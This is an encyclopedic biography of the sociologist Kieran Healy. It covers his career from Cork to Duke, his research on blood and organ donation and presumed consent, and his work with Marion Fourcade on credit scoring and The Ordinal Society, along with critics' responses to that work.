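# Kieran Healy: his career in sociology and his public writing

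## Education and academic posts, from Cork to Duke

Kieran Healy (born 1973) is an Irish sociologist and a professor of sociology at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. He works mainly in economic sociology, the study of how social ties, organizations and moral beliefs shape markets and exchange. His first book, *Last Best Gifts* (2006), is about blood and organ donors and the organizations that collect their donations. His long collaboration with Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, led to *The Ordinal Society* (2024), about how people are measured and ranked with digital data. Many readers outside sociology know him from Crooked Timber, a group blog he helped to found, or from his textbook *Data Visualization* (2018).

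In his Duke University profile, Healy describes much of this research as being about "exchange in human blood and organs, cultural goods, software, and ideas". He says there that his current work concerns the moral order of market society and the effect of models and measurement on how people are classified. He studies the two together mostly in consumer credit.

### Cork

Healy took a first-class joint honours BA in 1993 and a first-class MA in sociology in 1994, both at University College Cork, a college of the National University of Ireland. His MA thesis, which he lists in a CV from about 2013 as *The Language of Influence*, dealt with public debate and the politics of the X case. In that 1992 case, the Irish High Court barred a pregnant 14-year-old rape victim from travelling to England for an abortion. The Supreme Court then lifted the ban, holding that the constitution allowed abortion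 where the mother's life was at risk, including from suicide.

He was also a competitive debater. *The Irish Times* has run a national student debating contest since 1960, with prizes for the best team and the best individual speaker. The newspaper listed Healy as the individual winner for 1993, speaking for Cork's Philosophical Society, in a roll of winners published for the contest's sixtieth year. The motion was "That the natural government for Ireland is coalition". Some short biographies say only that he won the competition, but the team prize that year went to Brendan Foley and Gavan Titley of Trinity College Dublin.

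Healy left Ireland in 1995. In a blog post on Irish migration, Healy (2007) counted himself among "the last generation of Irish people to date" for whom leaving was a standard career path. He remarked on the bad timing, since the boom in immigration to Ireland began the same year.

### Princeton and economic sociology

Healy went to Princeton University on a graduate fellowship, passed his general examinations with distinction in 1998, took an MA the same year and completed his PhD in 2001. Princeton's sociology department strongly influenced American economic sociology, and its approach helps to explain the subjects he chose.

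Simple economic models of a market assume that buyers and sellers already know what they want, and predict the price at which they will trade. Economic sociologists study what such models take as given, such as why people trust one seller and not another, and who decides whether a thing may be sold at all. Mark Granovetter gave an influential answer in 1985. He argued that economic action is embedded in networks of personal relations, so a manager may stay with a supplier because they have dealt with each other for years, even when a stranger offers a lower price. Sociologists at Princeton put more emphasis on culture, meaning the shared beliefs and categories people use to decide what a transaction is and whether it is decent.

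In *The Education of a Sociologist*, Fourcade (2018) calls Princeton in those years "perhaps the center of the intellectual revival" of economic sociology. She had moved there by 1998, and she met Healy there. Her essay is a personal recollection written some twenty years later, and sociologists in other departments might dispute the ranking. But the cultural emphasis she describes is easy to confirm from the books and articles of the four sociologists she identifies as dominant: Viviana Zelizer, Frank Dobbin, Paul DiMaggio and Michèle Lamont.

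Zelizer's work is the closest to what Healy went on to do. Her history of life insurance in the United States explains why it sold slowly at first. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century found it offensive to put a price on a death, and the business grew only as insurers learned to present a policy as the moral duty of a responsible husband and father. Dobbin compared railway policy in the United States, Britain and France, and traced the differences to each country's ideas about how political and economic order comes about. DiMaggio and Walter Powell had asked why organizations in the same line of work come to resemble one another even when this does not make them more efficient. Lamont interviewed upper-middle-class men in France and the United States about whom they looked up to and whom they looked down on, to study how people turn moral judgments into social boundaries.

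Healy's CV does not list his dissertation supervisors, but other sources show his ties to the group. Healy (2009) called Lamont "a former teacher of mine" when he introduced her as a guest on Crooked Timber. Dobbin's 2004 edited collection, *The Sociology of the Economy*, includes a chapter by Healy on the organ transplant industry. Healy's dissertation, *Exchange in Blood and Organs*, examined goods that many people think should never have a price. The National Science Foundation supported the research with a grant in 2000, and the American Sociological Association, the discipline's main professional body in the United States, gave the thesis its dissertation award in 2002.

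As a student, Healy also wrote about wages and organized labour in the rich democracies with Bruce Western, then a sociologist at Princeton. Their 1999 article in the *European Sociological Review* compared two explanations for the slowdown in wage growth, recession and the decline of labour, and a 2001 chapter covered wage growth and labour's decline between 1965 and 1993. He does not seem to have returned to the topic, as Duke University's list of his journal articles includes nothing further on wages or unions. He continued his research on blood in his first job, and by 2000 he had already published an article from it in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

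### Arizona, Canberra, Stanford and Duke

Some of the posts overlap, so a table makes them easier to follow. The dates come from Healy's CV and, for Duke, from the university's list of appointments.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | Assistant professor of sociology, University of Arizona |
| 2003–2006 | Research fellow, Social and Political Theory Program, Australian National University |
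| 2008 | Associate professor of sociology, University of Arizona |
| 2008–2009 | Visiting associate professor of sociology, Duke University |
| 2008–2009 | Residential fellow, Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, Stanford University |
| 2009–2019 | Associate professor of sociology and in the Kenan Institute for Ethics, Duke University |
| 2016 | Director of graduate studies in sociology, Duke University |
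| 2019–2024 | Professor in the Kenan Institute for Ethics, Duke University |
| 2019–present | Professor of sociology, Duke University |

Healy kept his Arizona job during the Australian fellowship in Canberra, and he lists the assistant professorship as unbroken from 2001 to 2008. In 2003 Arizona gave him an award for mapping work on the geography of organ procurement. *Last Best Gifts* came out in 2006, the last year of the fellowship, and the next year it won a prize from an association of researchers who study nonprofit organizations and volunteering.

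The Canberra program also placed Healy among political philosophers. One of them, Robert Goodin, co-edited *A Companion to Contemporary Political Philosophy*, and Healy wrote the chapter on sociology for its second edition in 2007. He soon began to study philosophers as well. In 2009 and 2010 he gave a talk called "Specialization and Status in Philosophy" at Columbia, Michigan, Berkeley, Chicago and Princeton. In 2012 he spoke to the American Philosophical Association about the Gourmet Report, a ranking of philosophy departments by reputation.

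Healy's CV lists him as both visiting Duke and in residence at a Stanford center in 2008–09. The Stanford entry is unlikely to be a mistake, because Duke also lists the fellowship among his honours, under 2008. Neither Healy nor Duke explains how he divided his time. He had already attended a summer institute on economy and society at the Stanford center in 2006.

Healy's only current appointment at Duke University is his professorship of sociology, according to the university's list of appointments. He was also a member of the Kenan Institute for Ethics, Duke's center for research and teaching on ethics, for fifteen years. The same list shows that this affiliation ended in 2024, though biographies online still describe him as a member.

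His recent teaching leans towards methods. The courses that Duke University lists include Data Visualization for Social Science in spring 2024 and Organizations and Management that autumn. His latest listed course, in autumn 2025, is Modern Plain-Text Computing, which he also taught the year before. Plain text means files that any text editor can open, such as program code, rather than documents tied to one company's software. His interest in the subject dates back to at least 2011, when he published advice in *The Political Methodologist* on choosing software for research. Duke also lists a 2018–19 grant, awarded through Berkeley, for a project on credit markets and social stratification with Healy as principal investigator.

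### Child protective services: a study from the Duke years

Some of Healy's work at Duke has little to do with markets. In 2021 he published a study of child protective services with Frank Edwards and Sara Wakefield, both of Rutgers University–Newark, and Christopher Wildeman of Duke. These services are the public agencies in the United States that investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. *Contact with Child Protective Services is Pervasive but Unequally Distributed* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues, 2021).

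They used administrative data from the country's 20 most populous counties to study four levels of contact with the system. From mildest to most severe, these are an investigation, a confirmed finding of maltreatment, placement in foster care, and the termination of parental rights, in which a court permanently ends the legal tie between parent and child.

For each level, the researchers estimated cumulative prevalence, the share of children who will have that kind of contact at least once before they turn 18. A count for a single year is much lower, since most of the children whom an agency will ever investigate are not under investigation in any given year. Instead of following one group of children from birth to adulthood, the researchers took the rates at which children of each age first came into contact with the system over a short period, and calculated what would happen to a child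 who lived through all those ages at those rates. The result is a projection that holds only if the rates stay the same.

Edwards and colleagues found a median investigation rate of 34.5% across the 20 counties. The risk was above 10% for Black, Hispanic and White children in every county. It was highest for Black children, ranging from 32.9% in the lowest county to 62.8% in the highest. Some counties also had large racial and ethnic inequalities in what happened after an investigation. The figures measure how often the agencies step in, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences in families' circumstances and how much from differences in whom people report.

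ProPublica soon reported the top of that range, writing in its 2022 article *For Black Families in Phoenix, Child Welfare Investigations Are Constant Threat* that a Black child in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, had a 63% chance of seeing a parent investigated by age 18. ProPublica and NBC News had also made their own count from similar data and found that the state agency investigated the families of one in three Black children in the county between 2015 and 2019. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since the second covers only five years and the first covers a whole childhood.

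The version of the abstract on Duke's website gives a different median investigation rate, 41.3%. Healy's website and the Rutgers listing both give 34.5%, and the accompanying range matches what ProPublica reported a year later, so the lower figure seems to be the one to use. The paper also led to a dispute, and in December 2021 the journal printed a reply by Edwards and colleagues to Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues. Its title, "On honest mistakes and raceless children", suggests that the dispute was at least partly about an error and about children whose records do not state a race.

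The projection may also be out of date. Healy's three co-authors have since worked with Youngmin Yi of Wellesley College on national trends from 2016 to 2023, and Rutgers University-Newark summarized their results in *Before the COVID-19 Pandemic, Children's Likelihood of Coming in Contact*. The cumulative risk fell at all four levels, from investigation to the loss of parental rights, and began falling before the pandemic. If the large counties followed the national trend, a child born there now faces a lower risk than the 2021 figures imply.

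## Blood and organ donation as organized giving

In a 1994 survey, 44% of people in France said they had ever given blood, compared with 14% in neighbouring Luxembourg. Organ donation is just as uneven. In the early 2000s, northern Italian regions such as Piedmont often had two or three times as many organ donors per head as Calabria or Sicily. If donation depended only on generosity, the French would have to be three times as generous as Luxembourgers. Healy looked for a better explanation in his dissertation, *Exchange in Blood and Organs*, and in later work up to *Last Best Gifts* in 2006.

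### Titmuss, and Healy's answer

The modern debate starts with Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy. In *The Gift Relationship* (1971) he compared England, where blood donors were volunteers, with the United States, where many people sold it. Hepatitis was a chronic problem in American blood and almost absent from English blood. Titmuss reasoned that people who need the money have a motive to hide an illness, while volunteers gain nothing by lying. He also thought that paid suppliers drove volunteers away, and that giving to strangers held a society together.

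In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy credits Titmuss with unusual practical influence. In 1973 the US government announced a policy to move to an all-volunteer blood supply, and since 1974 American blood banks have bought almost no whole blood. Companies still pay people for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and make medicines from it.

Healy agreed with Titmuss that the way a country sets up its blood supply affects who gives. But most rich countries now rely on unpaid donors for both blood and organs, so whether donors are paid cannot explain why some of them collect far more than others.

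Healy's own answer starts from the fact that nobody can donate alone. A blood donor needs a clinic and someone to take the blood. For organ donation after death, hospital staff must recognize a possible donor, keep the body stable, confirm brain death and approach the family, and surgeons must then get the organs to patients within hours. Procurement organizations, which find donors, seek consent and collect blood or organs, therefore create the opportunities to give.

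They also decide whom to ask. In a 1975 survey of Americans who had never given blood, the two most common reasons were that nobody had asked them and that they had had no convenient opportunity. Finally, procurement staff tell people what a donation means. Many people once saw organ removal as desecration, and transplant advocates won them over partly by calling donation the "gift of life", which let grieving relatives see some good in a sudden death.

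### Blood donors in thirteen European countries

Healy (2000), in *Embedded Altruism*, tested this idea with the Eurobarometer, a public opinion survey run for the European Union. He used answers from the twelve countries then in the Union and from Norway, and grouped the countries by who collected most of the blood in each.

| Main collector | Share of people who had ever given blood |
|---|---|
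| State health service | France 44%, United Kingdom 32%, Ireland 27% |
| Red Cross | Germany 30%, Netherlands 28%, Belgium 20%, Luxembourg 14% |
| Blood banks, often tied to local hospitals | Greece 38%, Denmark 34%, Spain 24%, Italy 21%, Norway 16%, Portugal 16% |

State services did best at getting people to give at least once. The Red Cross reached fewer people but kept a larger share of them. In Luxembourg, 53% of donors had given many times, compared with 33% in France. France still had about twice as many repeat donors per head, because far more people there had given at least once.

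More surprisingly, regular churchgoers in all four Red Cross countries were 1.3 to 2.1 times as likely as others to have given blood in the past year. Healy found no significant effect of churchgoing in the other countries. Similarly, the correlation between blood donation and volunteering in general was almost exactly zero across all the countries but 0.81 among the Red Cross countries, though that second figure rests on only four cases.

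Healy attributed the pattern to how the Red Cross finds donors rather than to its beliefs, since it is a secular organization. Its local branches do relief and social work as well as collecting blood, and he argued that they recruit donors from among people who already volunteer. A state service collects blood as part of running hospitals and has fewer contacts with volunteers. On this account, the collector affects both how many people donate blood and what kind of act donation is.

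Donor associations mattered too. Denmark's grew out of a corps of young adult scouts, formed in 1932, who agreed to come to hospitals when called. After Healy allowed for personal characteristics and the type of collector, people in the five countries with such associations were about 2.8 times as likely to have ever given blood as people in the other countries. The additional donors were disproportionately men.

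The comparison is limited because the survey counted donors rather than litres of blood and covered a single year. The four Red Cross countries are also neighbours, so their shared history could account for some of what Healy attributed to the Red Cross. He conceded that culture played a role too. Among countries where blood banks collected most of the blood, women gave much less often than men in Italy, Greece and Portugal but not in Denmark or Norway.

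### Organ procurement in the United States

Comparisons within the United States are tighter. About sixty organizations procure organs there, each in its own territory, and all are subject to the same federal ban on buying them. Differences between the organizations therefore cannot come from whether organs are donated or sold.

In *Altruism as an Organizational Problem* (2004), Healy compared how well organ procurement organizations obtained organs from people who had died. He called this kind of giving "one-shot" because a family will probably be asked only once and cannot form a habit of saying yes, as a regular blood donor can. He expected more giving where an organization had more resources, a wider reach and more persistence. Those with more resources and wider reach did have higher procurement rates. In a blog post with the same title (2004), Healy complained that both sides of the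 debate over paying donor families overlooked the logistical work of procuring organs.

The direction of cause is less certain. Transplant centers pay for the organs they receive, so a large budget may partly result from a high procurement rate. The journalist Virginia Postrel, who reviewed *Last Best Gifts* for *The New York Times*, reported in *Grim Harvest* (2007) that basic organizational differences, such as budget and number of hospitals served, and regional ones, such as population density and race, together explained only about half of the variation. She attributed the rest to something like "management". That is a reasonable guess, but the unexplained variation could come from anything Healy did not measure.

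A case from the book gives the guess some support. South Carolina's procurement agency raised its donation rate by 83% after 1997. It increased its field staff from 8 to 21, and it stopped having the same person explain brain death to a family and then ask for the organs. Because the agency made both changes, it is unclear from this case how much each contributed.

Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Efficiency Saves Lives* (2005) said that efficient organizations would increase donation more than either moral appeals or money. That claim goes further than Healy's evidence. None of the organizations in his study could pay for organs, so he could not test the effect of payment.

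### Presumed consent: the law and the organization behind it

Presumed consent is a legal rule that treats people as organ donors after death unless they have opted out. Under the alternative, informed consent, someone has to agree to the donation. Campaigners for presumed consent in Britain and the United States often cited Spain, which had both a presumed-consent law and a very high donation rate. In *Do Presumed-Consent Laws Raise Organ Procurement Rates?*, Healy (2006) examined the question using data from 17 rich countries between 1990 and 2002.

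Healy looked first at what doctors did in practice. In theory, presumed consent lets them take organs without the family's agreement, but Austria was the only country in the study where relatives clearly had no say. Doctors in Spain, France, Italy, Norway and Sweden still let relatives refuse. So any effect these laws had did not come from taking the decision away from families.

Healy saw two other ways the laws might be linked to higher donation rates. Staff might ask relatives whether they knew of any objection instead of asking for permission, which would make donation the expected answer. Or governments that pass such laws might also spend more on transplant teams, and that spending, rather than the laws, could raise the rates.

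He then estimated the difference between the two groups of countries, controlling for national income, public health spending, and deaths from road accidents and strokes, which are the causes of death for many organ donors. Across all 17 countries, presumed consent was associated with 3.2 more donors per million people, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The model also fitted Spain and Italy badly. Without them, the difference was 2.5 donors per million in his results table (2.7 in his text), on a base of about 15, and fell just short of statistical significance.

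Spain and Italy are the best evidence for the role of organization. Spain's donation rate rose from 14.3 donors per million in 1989 to 21.7 in 1992, though its consent law had not changed since 1979. The change was in hospitals, where Spain put trained coordinators, most of them doctors, in charge of finding donors and talking to families. It also reimbursed hospitals for the cost. Italian regions copied the approach, and Tuscany doubled its rate in a year. Italy's average rate for 1998–2002 was about 175% higher than for 1990–1994.

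Healy's case is strong on why donation rates grew, because an unchanged law cannot explain a sudden rise. It is weaker on why presumed-consent countries had slightly higher rates on average. He thought they had paid more attention to organizing transplants, but he had no measure of staffing or training that he could compare across countries. Much of the evidence on Spain also came from Rafael Matesanz, who had led the country's national transplant organization and had an interest in its reputation. No country in the data switched from one consent system to the other, so Healy could not compare rates before and after a change.

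Other researchers have reached mixed results. Abadie and Gay (2004), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, studied 22 countries and found a sizeable positive effect after controlling for other influences. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2020), a systematic review, called opt-out rules a promising way to raise consent, donation and transplant rates. But when Adam Arshad and colleagues compared 35 countries in 2019, they found no significant difference in donation after death, and fewer living donors under opt-out. In 2024 Mattea Dallacker and colleagues found no increase in donation in five countries after they switched to opt-out. This before-and-after comparison is closer to the test Healy lacked, and the result fits his view that a new law does little by itself.

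In a 2010 *New York Times* forum, Healy warned that presumed consent might revive old fears of surgeons taking organs from patients who might still live. *Presumed Consent in theory and practice* (Healy 2010) quotes a blog that called this ridiculous, since anyone so worried could opt out. But relatives usually still make the decision, and they may not trust the hospital. Many American procurement organizations have opposed presumed consent laws because they too fear a backlash.

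### HIV in the blood supply

The arrival of AIDS tested Titmuss's claim that unpaid blood is safer. In *The emergence of HIV in the U.S. blood supply* (1999), Healy asked why American blood banks and plasma companies reacted differently to the same information. The blood banks were nonprofits that depended on volunteers, while the companies paid suppliers for plasma and made it into clotting products for people with haemophilia.

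In 1982 and early 1983 there was no test for the virus, and nobody knew for certain that blood could carry it. Plasma companies started turning away people from high-risk groups sooner than blood banks, which resisted asking donors direct questions about their sex lives.

Healy explained the difference by whom each side depended on most. Blood banks were always short of donors and did not want to insult them, and patients who need transfusions rarely choose which blood bank supplies them. Plasma companies could easily replace their paid suppliers, but customers were harder to replace because people with haemophilia had an active national organization and could buy from a competitor. The evidence was ambiguous enough that blood banks took it as a reason to wait and the companies took it as a reason to screen. Healy called this a "negotiated information order", in which organizations with different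 interests work out among themselves what they will treat as known.

Titmuss's argument about honesty also failed here, because volunteers had no motive to lie but those with HIV generally did not know they had it. Commercial plasma was still unsafe. Manufacturers mixed plasma from thousands of people, so one infected supplier could contaminate a whole batch, and about half of Americans with haemophilia caught the virus. Healy claimed only that the companies had behaved more responsibly in some respects. The Institute of Medicine, which investigated the episode for the US government, also concluded that the blood system had dealt badly with a new and uncertain threat.

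### *Last Best Gifts* and the argument over commodification

*Last Best Gifts* brings these studies together in an argument about commodification, or turning something into a good that is bought and sold. Titmuss feared that a market would take over anything not protected by law and destroy the social ties around it. Healy calls this the "boundless" view of markets. He objects that its supporters dislike markets yet accept that nothing in a society's habits or beliefs can restrain markets. In his view, buyers and sellers also work within relationships, rules and ideas of decency, so a sale can have a social meaning as a gift can.

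In Healy's view, supporters of payment make a different mistake. The economists Gary Becker and Julio Elias proposed paying for organs, and Slee (2006), in *Economists and Sociologists on Organs*, compared their reasoning with Healy's book. Becker argued that there would be no shortage if altruism were strong enough, which treats altruism as a fixed quantity. Healy thinks it depends on "organizational mechanisms that provide people with reasons and opportunities to give", and that better procurement can increase it.

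He therefore neither defends a ban on payment nor calls for a market. He wants to know who would approach the donor, what they would say, and whether both sides would think the terms fair. But better organization might still leave a shortage, and Becker's question would then need an answer.

In her review, Postrel admired the book's account of organizations but said that its major shortcoming was its neglect of living donors. About 68,000 of the 94,000 Americans then waiting for an organ needed a kidney. She argued that too few people died in the right circumstances to supply them all, however well procurement organizations worked. A healthy person can give one kidney and live normally with the other, and living donors already supplied nearly 40% of kidney transplants.

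Postrel was not a neutral reader, since she had given a kidney to a friend and wrote regularly about the organ shortage and market incentives. Healy (2007) mentioned both facts in *Last Best Gifts in the NYT* but still called her review "generous and perceptive". Her objection is serious because most of his evidence on organs concerns families deciding for someone who has died. A living donor faces surgery and has time to think, and payment might matter more to that decision.

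The sociologist Jane Allyn Piliavin reviewed *Last Best Gifts* for *Social Forces* (Piliavin 2008). In 2000, Healy had cited a study she co-wrote, on how Americans come to see themselves as regular blood donors, as an example of research focused on individuals. She nonetheless found the book's HIV chapter "very compelling" and thought it made a strong case that safety depended on an organization's relationships with its suppliers and recipients, rather than on whether the suppliers gave or sold.

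*Last Best Gifts* won ARNOVA's Outstanding Book Award in 2007. It was also a finalist for the C. Wright Mills Award, a prize for books on social problems.

### Kidney exchange and "repugnance"

Healy later turned to living donors with Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor then at Duke. In 2010 he had visited her seminar on "Taboo Trades and Forbidden Markets" to discuss the book and his work on presumed consent, as she recounted in *Kieran Healy On The Irrelevance of Law (and Motives)* (2010). Their first joint article, "Custom, Contract, and Kidney Exchange", came out in the *Duke Law Journal* in 2012.

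Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor, often a spouse or relative, whose kidney does not match. In the simplest version, two such pairs swap, and each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Surgeons usually operate on everyone at the same time so that nobody can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A chain can help more people, and it starts with a volunteer who gives to a stranger. The stranger's willing donor then gives to a patient in another pair, perhaps months later, and that patient's donor continues the chain.

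When the surgeries in a kidney exchange are not simultaneous, a donor whose partner already has a kidney can walk away, and a court would not order surgery. This problem interested Healy and Krawiec. The arrangement resembles both a gift that each person passes on and a contract that trades a promise for something of value, but neither model fits well. US law has banned organ transfers for "valuable consideration" since 1984, and Congress had to clarify in 2007 that paired exchanges were legal. Healy and Krawiec noted that most exchanges were still simultaneous. They suggested that coordinators could make longer chains work by developing the language of gifts, or by borrowing the form of a contract without its legal force.

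In 2017 they wrote "Repugnance Management and Transactions in the Body" for economists. Alvin Roth, an economist who helped to design kidney exchanges, calls transactions "repugnant" when some people want to make them and others want to stop them. Kidney exchange avoids much of that opposition by excluding payment, though each donor gives a kidney on the understanding that a particular patient will get one in return.

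## The work with Marion Fourcade on markets, classification and ranking

Healy's research on organs dealt with moral limits on what people may sell. With Marion Fourcade, he turned to the moral judgments people make in ordinary markets, especially how companies judge their customers.

When Healy and Fourcade met at Princeton, she was finishing a Harvard dissertation on the economics profession in three countries. In her 2018 essay, Fourcade guesses that being foreigners brought them closer, and says they shared an interest in "morality, judgment and classification in the economy". She contrasts his "Anglo-empiricism" with her own "spontaneous retreats into French theory". Twenty years later, she thought their styles had converged so much that each new piece felt more like "the product of one mind rather than two".

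Fourcade and Healy divided the empirical research. One led a quantitative project on credit scores and inequality, and the other led an interview project on how companies harvest and circulate digital data. Fourcade does not say who led which, but Healy probably led the credit project, given his 2018–19 grant on credit markets.

### Rival views of market society

Their first joint article, "Moral Views of Market Society", came out in the *Annual Review of Sociology* in 2007. It starts from the work of the economist Albert Hirschman, one of Fourcade's intellectual heroes, who had identified three rival views in the debate about how markets affect morals. Some writers thought that commerce civilizes people, because a trader who wants repeat business has to be honest and polite. Others thought that it destroys social ties, as Titmuss feared a market in blood would. A third group thought markets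 too feeble to do much of either, because older customs and institutions still decide how people trade.

Fourcade and Healy added a fourth view, which they called "moralized markets". On this view, a market already contains ideas about who deserves what, and sociologists can study the tools that put those ideas into practice. Their later work builds on this view, because a credit score is one such tool. In *Tales of light and darkness* (2025), Fourcade and Healy say they still follow the 2007 approach. They set aside moral indignation and detailed policy advice to study how algorithms produce "moral intuitions about deservingness".

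### Credit scores and classification situations

In *Classification Situations* (2013), Fourcade and Healy extended the sociologist Max Weber's idea of class to consumer markets. Weber thought that people belong to the same class when their position in a market gives them similar life chances, meaning opportunities to obtain goods, security and standing. Later sociologists usually applied this idea to the labour market, where prospects depend on property and skills. Fourcade and Healy argued that market institutions such as banks now sort people by predicted risk, and that the resulting category affects what each person can get and at what price. They called a person's position in these categories a classification situation. Their main example is American consumer credit.

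A credit score is a number that summarizes how a person has borrowed and repaid, and lenders use it to predict whether that person will repay a new loan. In the early 1970s, federal rules stopped American lenders from using race, sex or marital status to decide who qualified. Lenders turned to scores based on each applicant's own record, and many people banks had once refused could now borrow. But lenders could also charge a different interest rate for each range of scores, which created new divisions among borrowers.

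Suppose two people each borrow $20,000 for a car and repay it over five years. The borrower with a high credit score pays 6% interest and the one with a low score pays 15% (both rates are invented for illustration). The first pays $387 a month and about $3,200 in total interest. The second pays $476 a month and about $8,550 in total interest.

Now suppose both borrowers lose some wages in the same month. The first has a smaller bill, and perhaps a parent who will cover it. The second misses a payment, the lender reports it, and the borrower's score falls, which makes the next loan even more expensive. On record, the first borrower looks responsible and the second irresponsible, because the lost wages and any help from a parent are left out.

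The damage can spread beyond loans, because landlords, employers and insurers also check credit records. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas calls this "off-label" use, borrowing the term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. Someone who loses a job offer over a bad credit report will find it harder to repay debts, and their score will fall again. Fourcade and Healy concluded that classification situations "may have become the engine of modern class situations".

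A low credit score can help cause the default it predicts, because lenders charge the borrower a higher rate, which makes the payments harder to keep up. This can happen even if, as a lender could argue, people with low scores default more often and the higher rate only covers the losses. The size of this effect depends on how many of the borrowers who defaulted would have kept up their payments at the lower rate.

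### The capital in a digital record

In the third article, *Seeing like a market* (2017), Fourcade and Healy asked what companies can see of their customers and why they want to see so much. The title alludes to James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book on how governments simplify societies in order to run them.

Part of their answer is a "data imperative". Companies collect personal data because consultants recommend it, competitors do it and technology allows it. They often do so before anyone knows what the data is for, assuming it will be valuable one day. Governments made much of this possible. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in the 1930s solely to track earnings for a benefits program, but the tax authorities adopted them in the early 1960s, and from 1970 banks had to collect them from customers. Credit bureaus could then match records that different banks held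 on the same person.

The article's main new idea is eigencapital, which Fourcade and Healy also call "übercapital". It is the advantage a person gets from a good digital record, such as better prices, quicker service and the benefit of the doubt. The idea builds on the work of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people hold other kinds of capital besides money, such as education, cultivated taste and useful connections. The name "eigencapital" comes from eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which statisticians use to reduce a large set of measurements to a few underlying dimensions.

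Eigencapital differs from a classification situation because a person with a bad record can still be very profitable. Companies pay well for lists of people with gambling problems, for example. Healy made a similar point about banking in a 2024 interview on Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast. Policymakers had long worried about people without bank accounts, and from the 1970s banks accepted many of them as customers. The banks then learned to make money from poor customers through late fees and overdraft charges.

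The best evidence in the 2017 article is a set of small incidents. A card company declined Fourcade's credit card at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland, and the clerk blamed the location. The card worked in Berkeley a few minutes later. The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers by paying in cash where she could. When her husband tried to buy $500 of Amazon gift cards with cash to pay for a stroller, the shop told him it had to report such transactions to the authorities.

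These stories show how the systems can treat people, but not how often they do so. Fourcade and Healy admitted that eigencapital was mostly a possibility and that real systems still produced absurd recommendations and "terrible dates". They warned sociologists not to assume that engineers would fail to fix these problems.

### *The Ordinal Society*

*The Ordinal Society* (2024) extends the argument from markets to government, politics and people's sense of themselves. In their summary, Fourcade and Healy define an ordinal society as one "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement". "Ordinal" refers to rank order, as in first, second and third, and is also a play on *ordinateur*, the French word for computer. Healy told Carroll that IBM France adopted the French word in the 1950s on the advice of a Latin professor, who noted its old religious sense of a God who brings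 order to the world.

The book's account of data collection begins with companies offering search, email and social networks as gifts, for which users gave information about themselves in return. Fourcade and Healy call this a "Maussian bargain" after Marcel Mauss, the anthropologist who showed that gifts create obligations. Healy does not think that corporations simply forced this arrangement on the public, since many people liked being online but were glad to let a company run the websites for them.

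Companies use the data to sort people into categories and then rank them. Healy said that "before you can rank things, you must name them first". The names are partly a matter of convention, which he illustrates in talks with diagrams of the different ways French and American butchers cut up a cow. But categories rarely stay unranked, because a ranking makes decisions much easier. *Every Relevant Detail*, an essay on the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives dating apps as an example. A user's wins and losses with other users add up to a rank, which the app can use to suggest matches.

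People have always ranked one another, so Fourcade and Healy also have to explain why the new rankings seem fair. They argue that it is because the rankings are based on behaviour. Lenders once turned women down for being women, but a lender that turns a woman down over missed payments seems to be judging her by her own acts rather than by her group. Healy argued that the circumstances behind those acts are lost because everything is recorded as a choice. People with good scores then take credit for their advantages, beginning, in his words, with "your excellent choice of parents".

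Better records also take away a kind of freedom that Fourcade and Healy call "interstitial liberty". When organizations shared little information, a person could move to another town and start again. Healy said that opting out is still possible but puts a person at a disadvantage, because institutions cannot even classify them. He was also doubtful about privacy rules that rely on each user's consent, such as the European Union's, since most people click "accept all" to get to the page.

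### The critics and the replies

Two journals ran symposia on the book in 2025, and Fourcade and Healy replied in both. In *Ordinal Exchanges*, Healy (2025) also lists reviews by Barbara Kiviat, Laura Nelson and Michael Sauder. Fourcade and Healy had cited Sauder's 2007 study with Wendy Espeland, on how law schools change their behaviour to suit rankings, as evidence that scores affect conduct.

Nitsan Chorev, a sociologist at Brown University, doubted that anyone would want one overall ranking of a person, because credit card companies and university admissions offices need to know different things. In *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, Chorev (2025) saw little evidence of a single score outside China. Fourcade and Healy replied that they had never predicted one. They had used "eigencapital" to mean a whole profile, which different institutions read in different ways, and they pointed out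 that even China has several social credit systems. They agreed with Chorev that researchers should study how people convert online popularity into money. They expect popularity to be easier to convert than good taste, because online influence is already a number.

Chorev also questioned the claim that digital life splits people into ever narrower identities and so weakens solidarity. Chorev noted that Black Lives Matter welcomed people who were not Black, and that many Jewish activists joined the movement in support of Palestinians. Fourcade and Healy did not discuss these cases in their reply. In the other symposium they repeated that solidarity had become harder to build. That may be true, but they still need to explain cases like Chorev's.

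Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra of the University of California, San Diego, asked where the ordinal society exists. Mexico and Brazil both use Facebook more per head than the United States does, but Pardo-Guerra found no direct equivalent in either country of Credit Karma, which helps people track their credit scores. People can evidently spend much of their time on their phones without caring much about their scores. Fourcade and Healy conceded that such differences matter and that one book could not cover them. They added that governments in poorer countries may rank people even where advertisers do not, because many now pay benefits through digital systems.

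Pardo-Guerra also asked whether all this was inevitable. Fourcade and Healy said no, and identified early web companies' decision to rely on advertising for income as a turning point. Without it, companies would have had much less reason to record what everyone did.

The most technical dispute is with Greta Krippner, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, who thought the book had a "somewhat totalizing feel". Her main counterexample was insurance. Car insurers advertise prices based on how each customer drives, but Krippner said they still set most prices by group, using categories such as age, gender and marital status. She thought scoring had failed or stalled in other places too. She suggested making "unbundling" the central idea instead, meaning the breaking up of products, institutions and identities into smaller pieces. That idea leaves more room for hope, since people can also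 use the pieces to build new identities.

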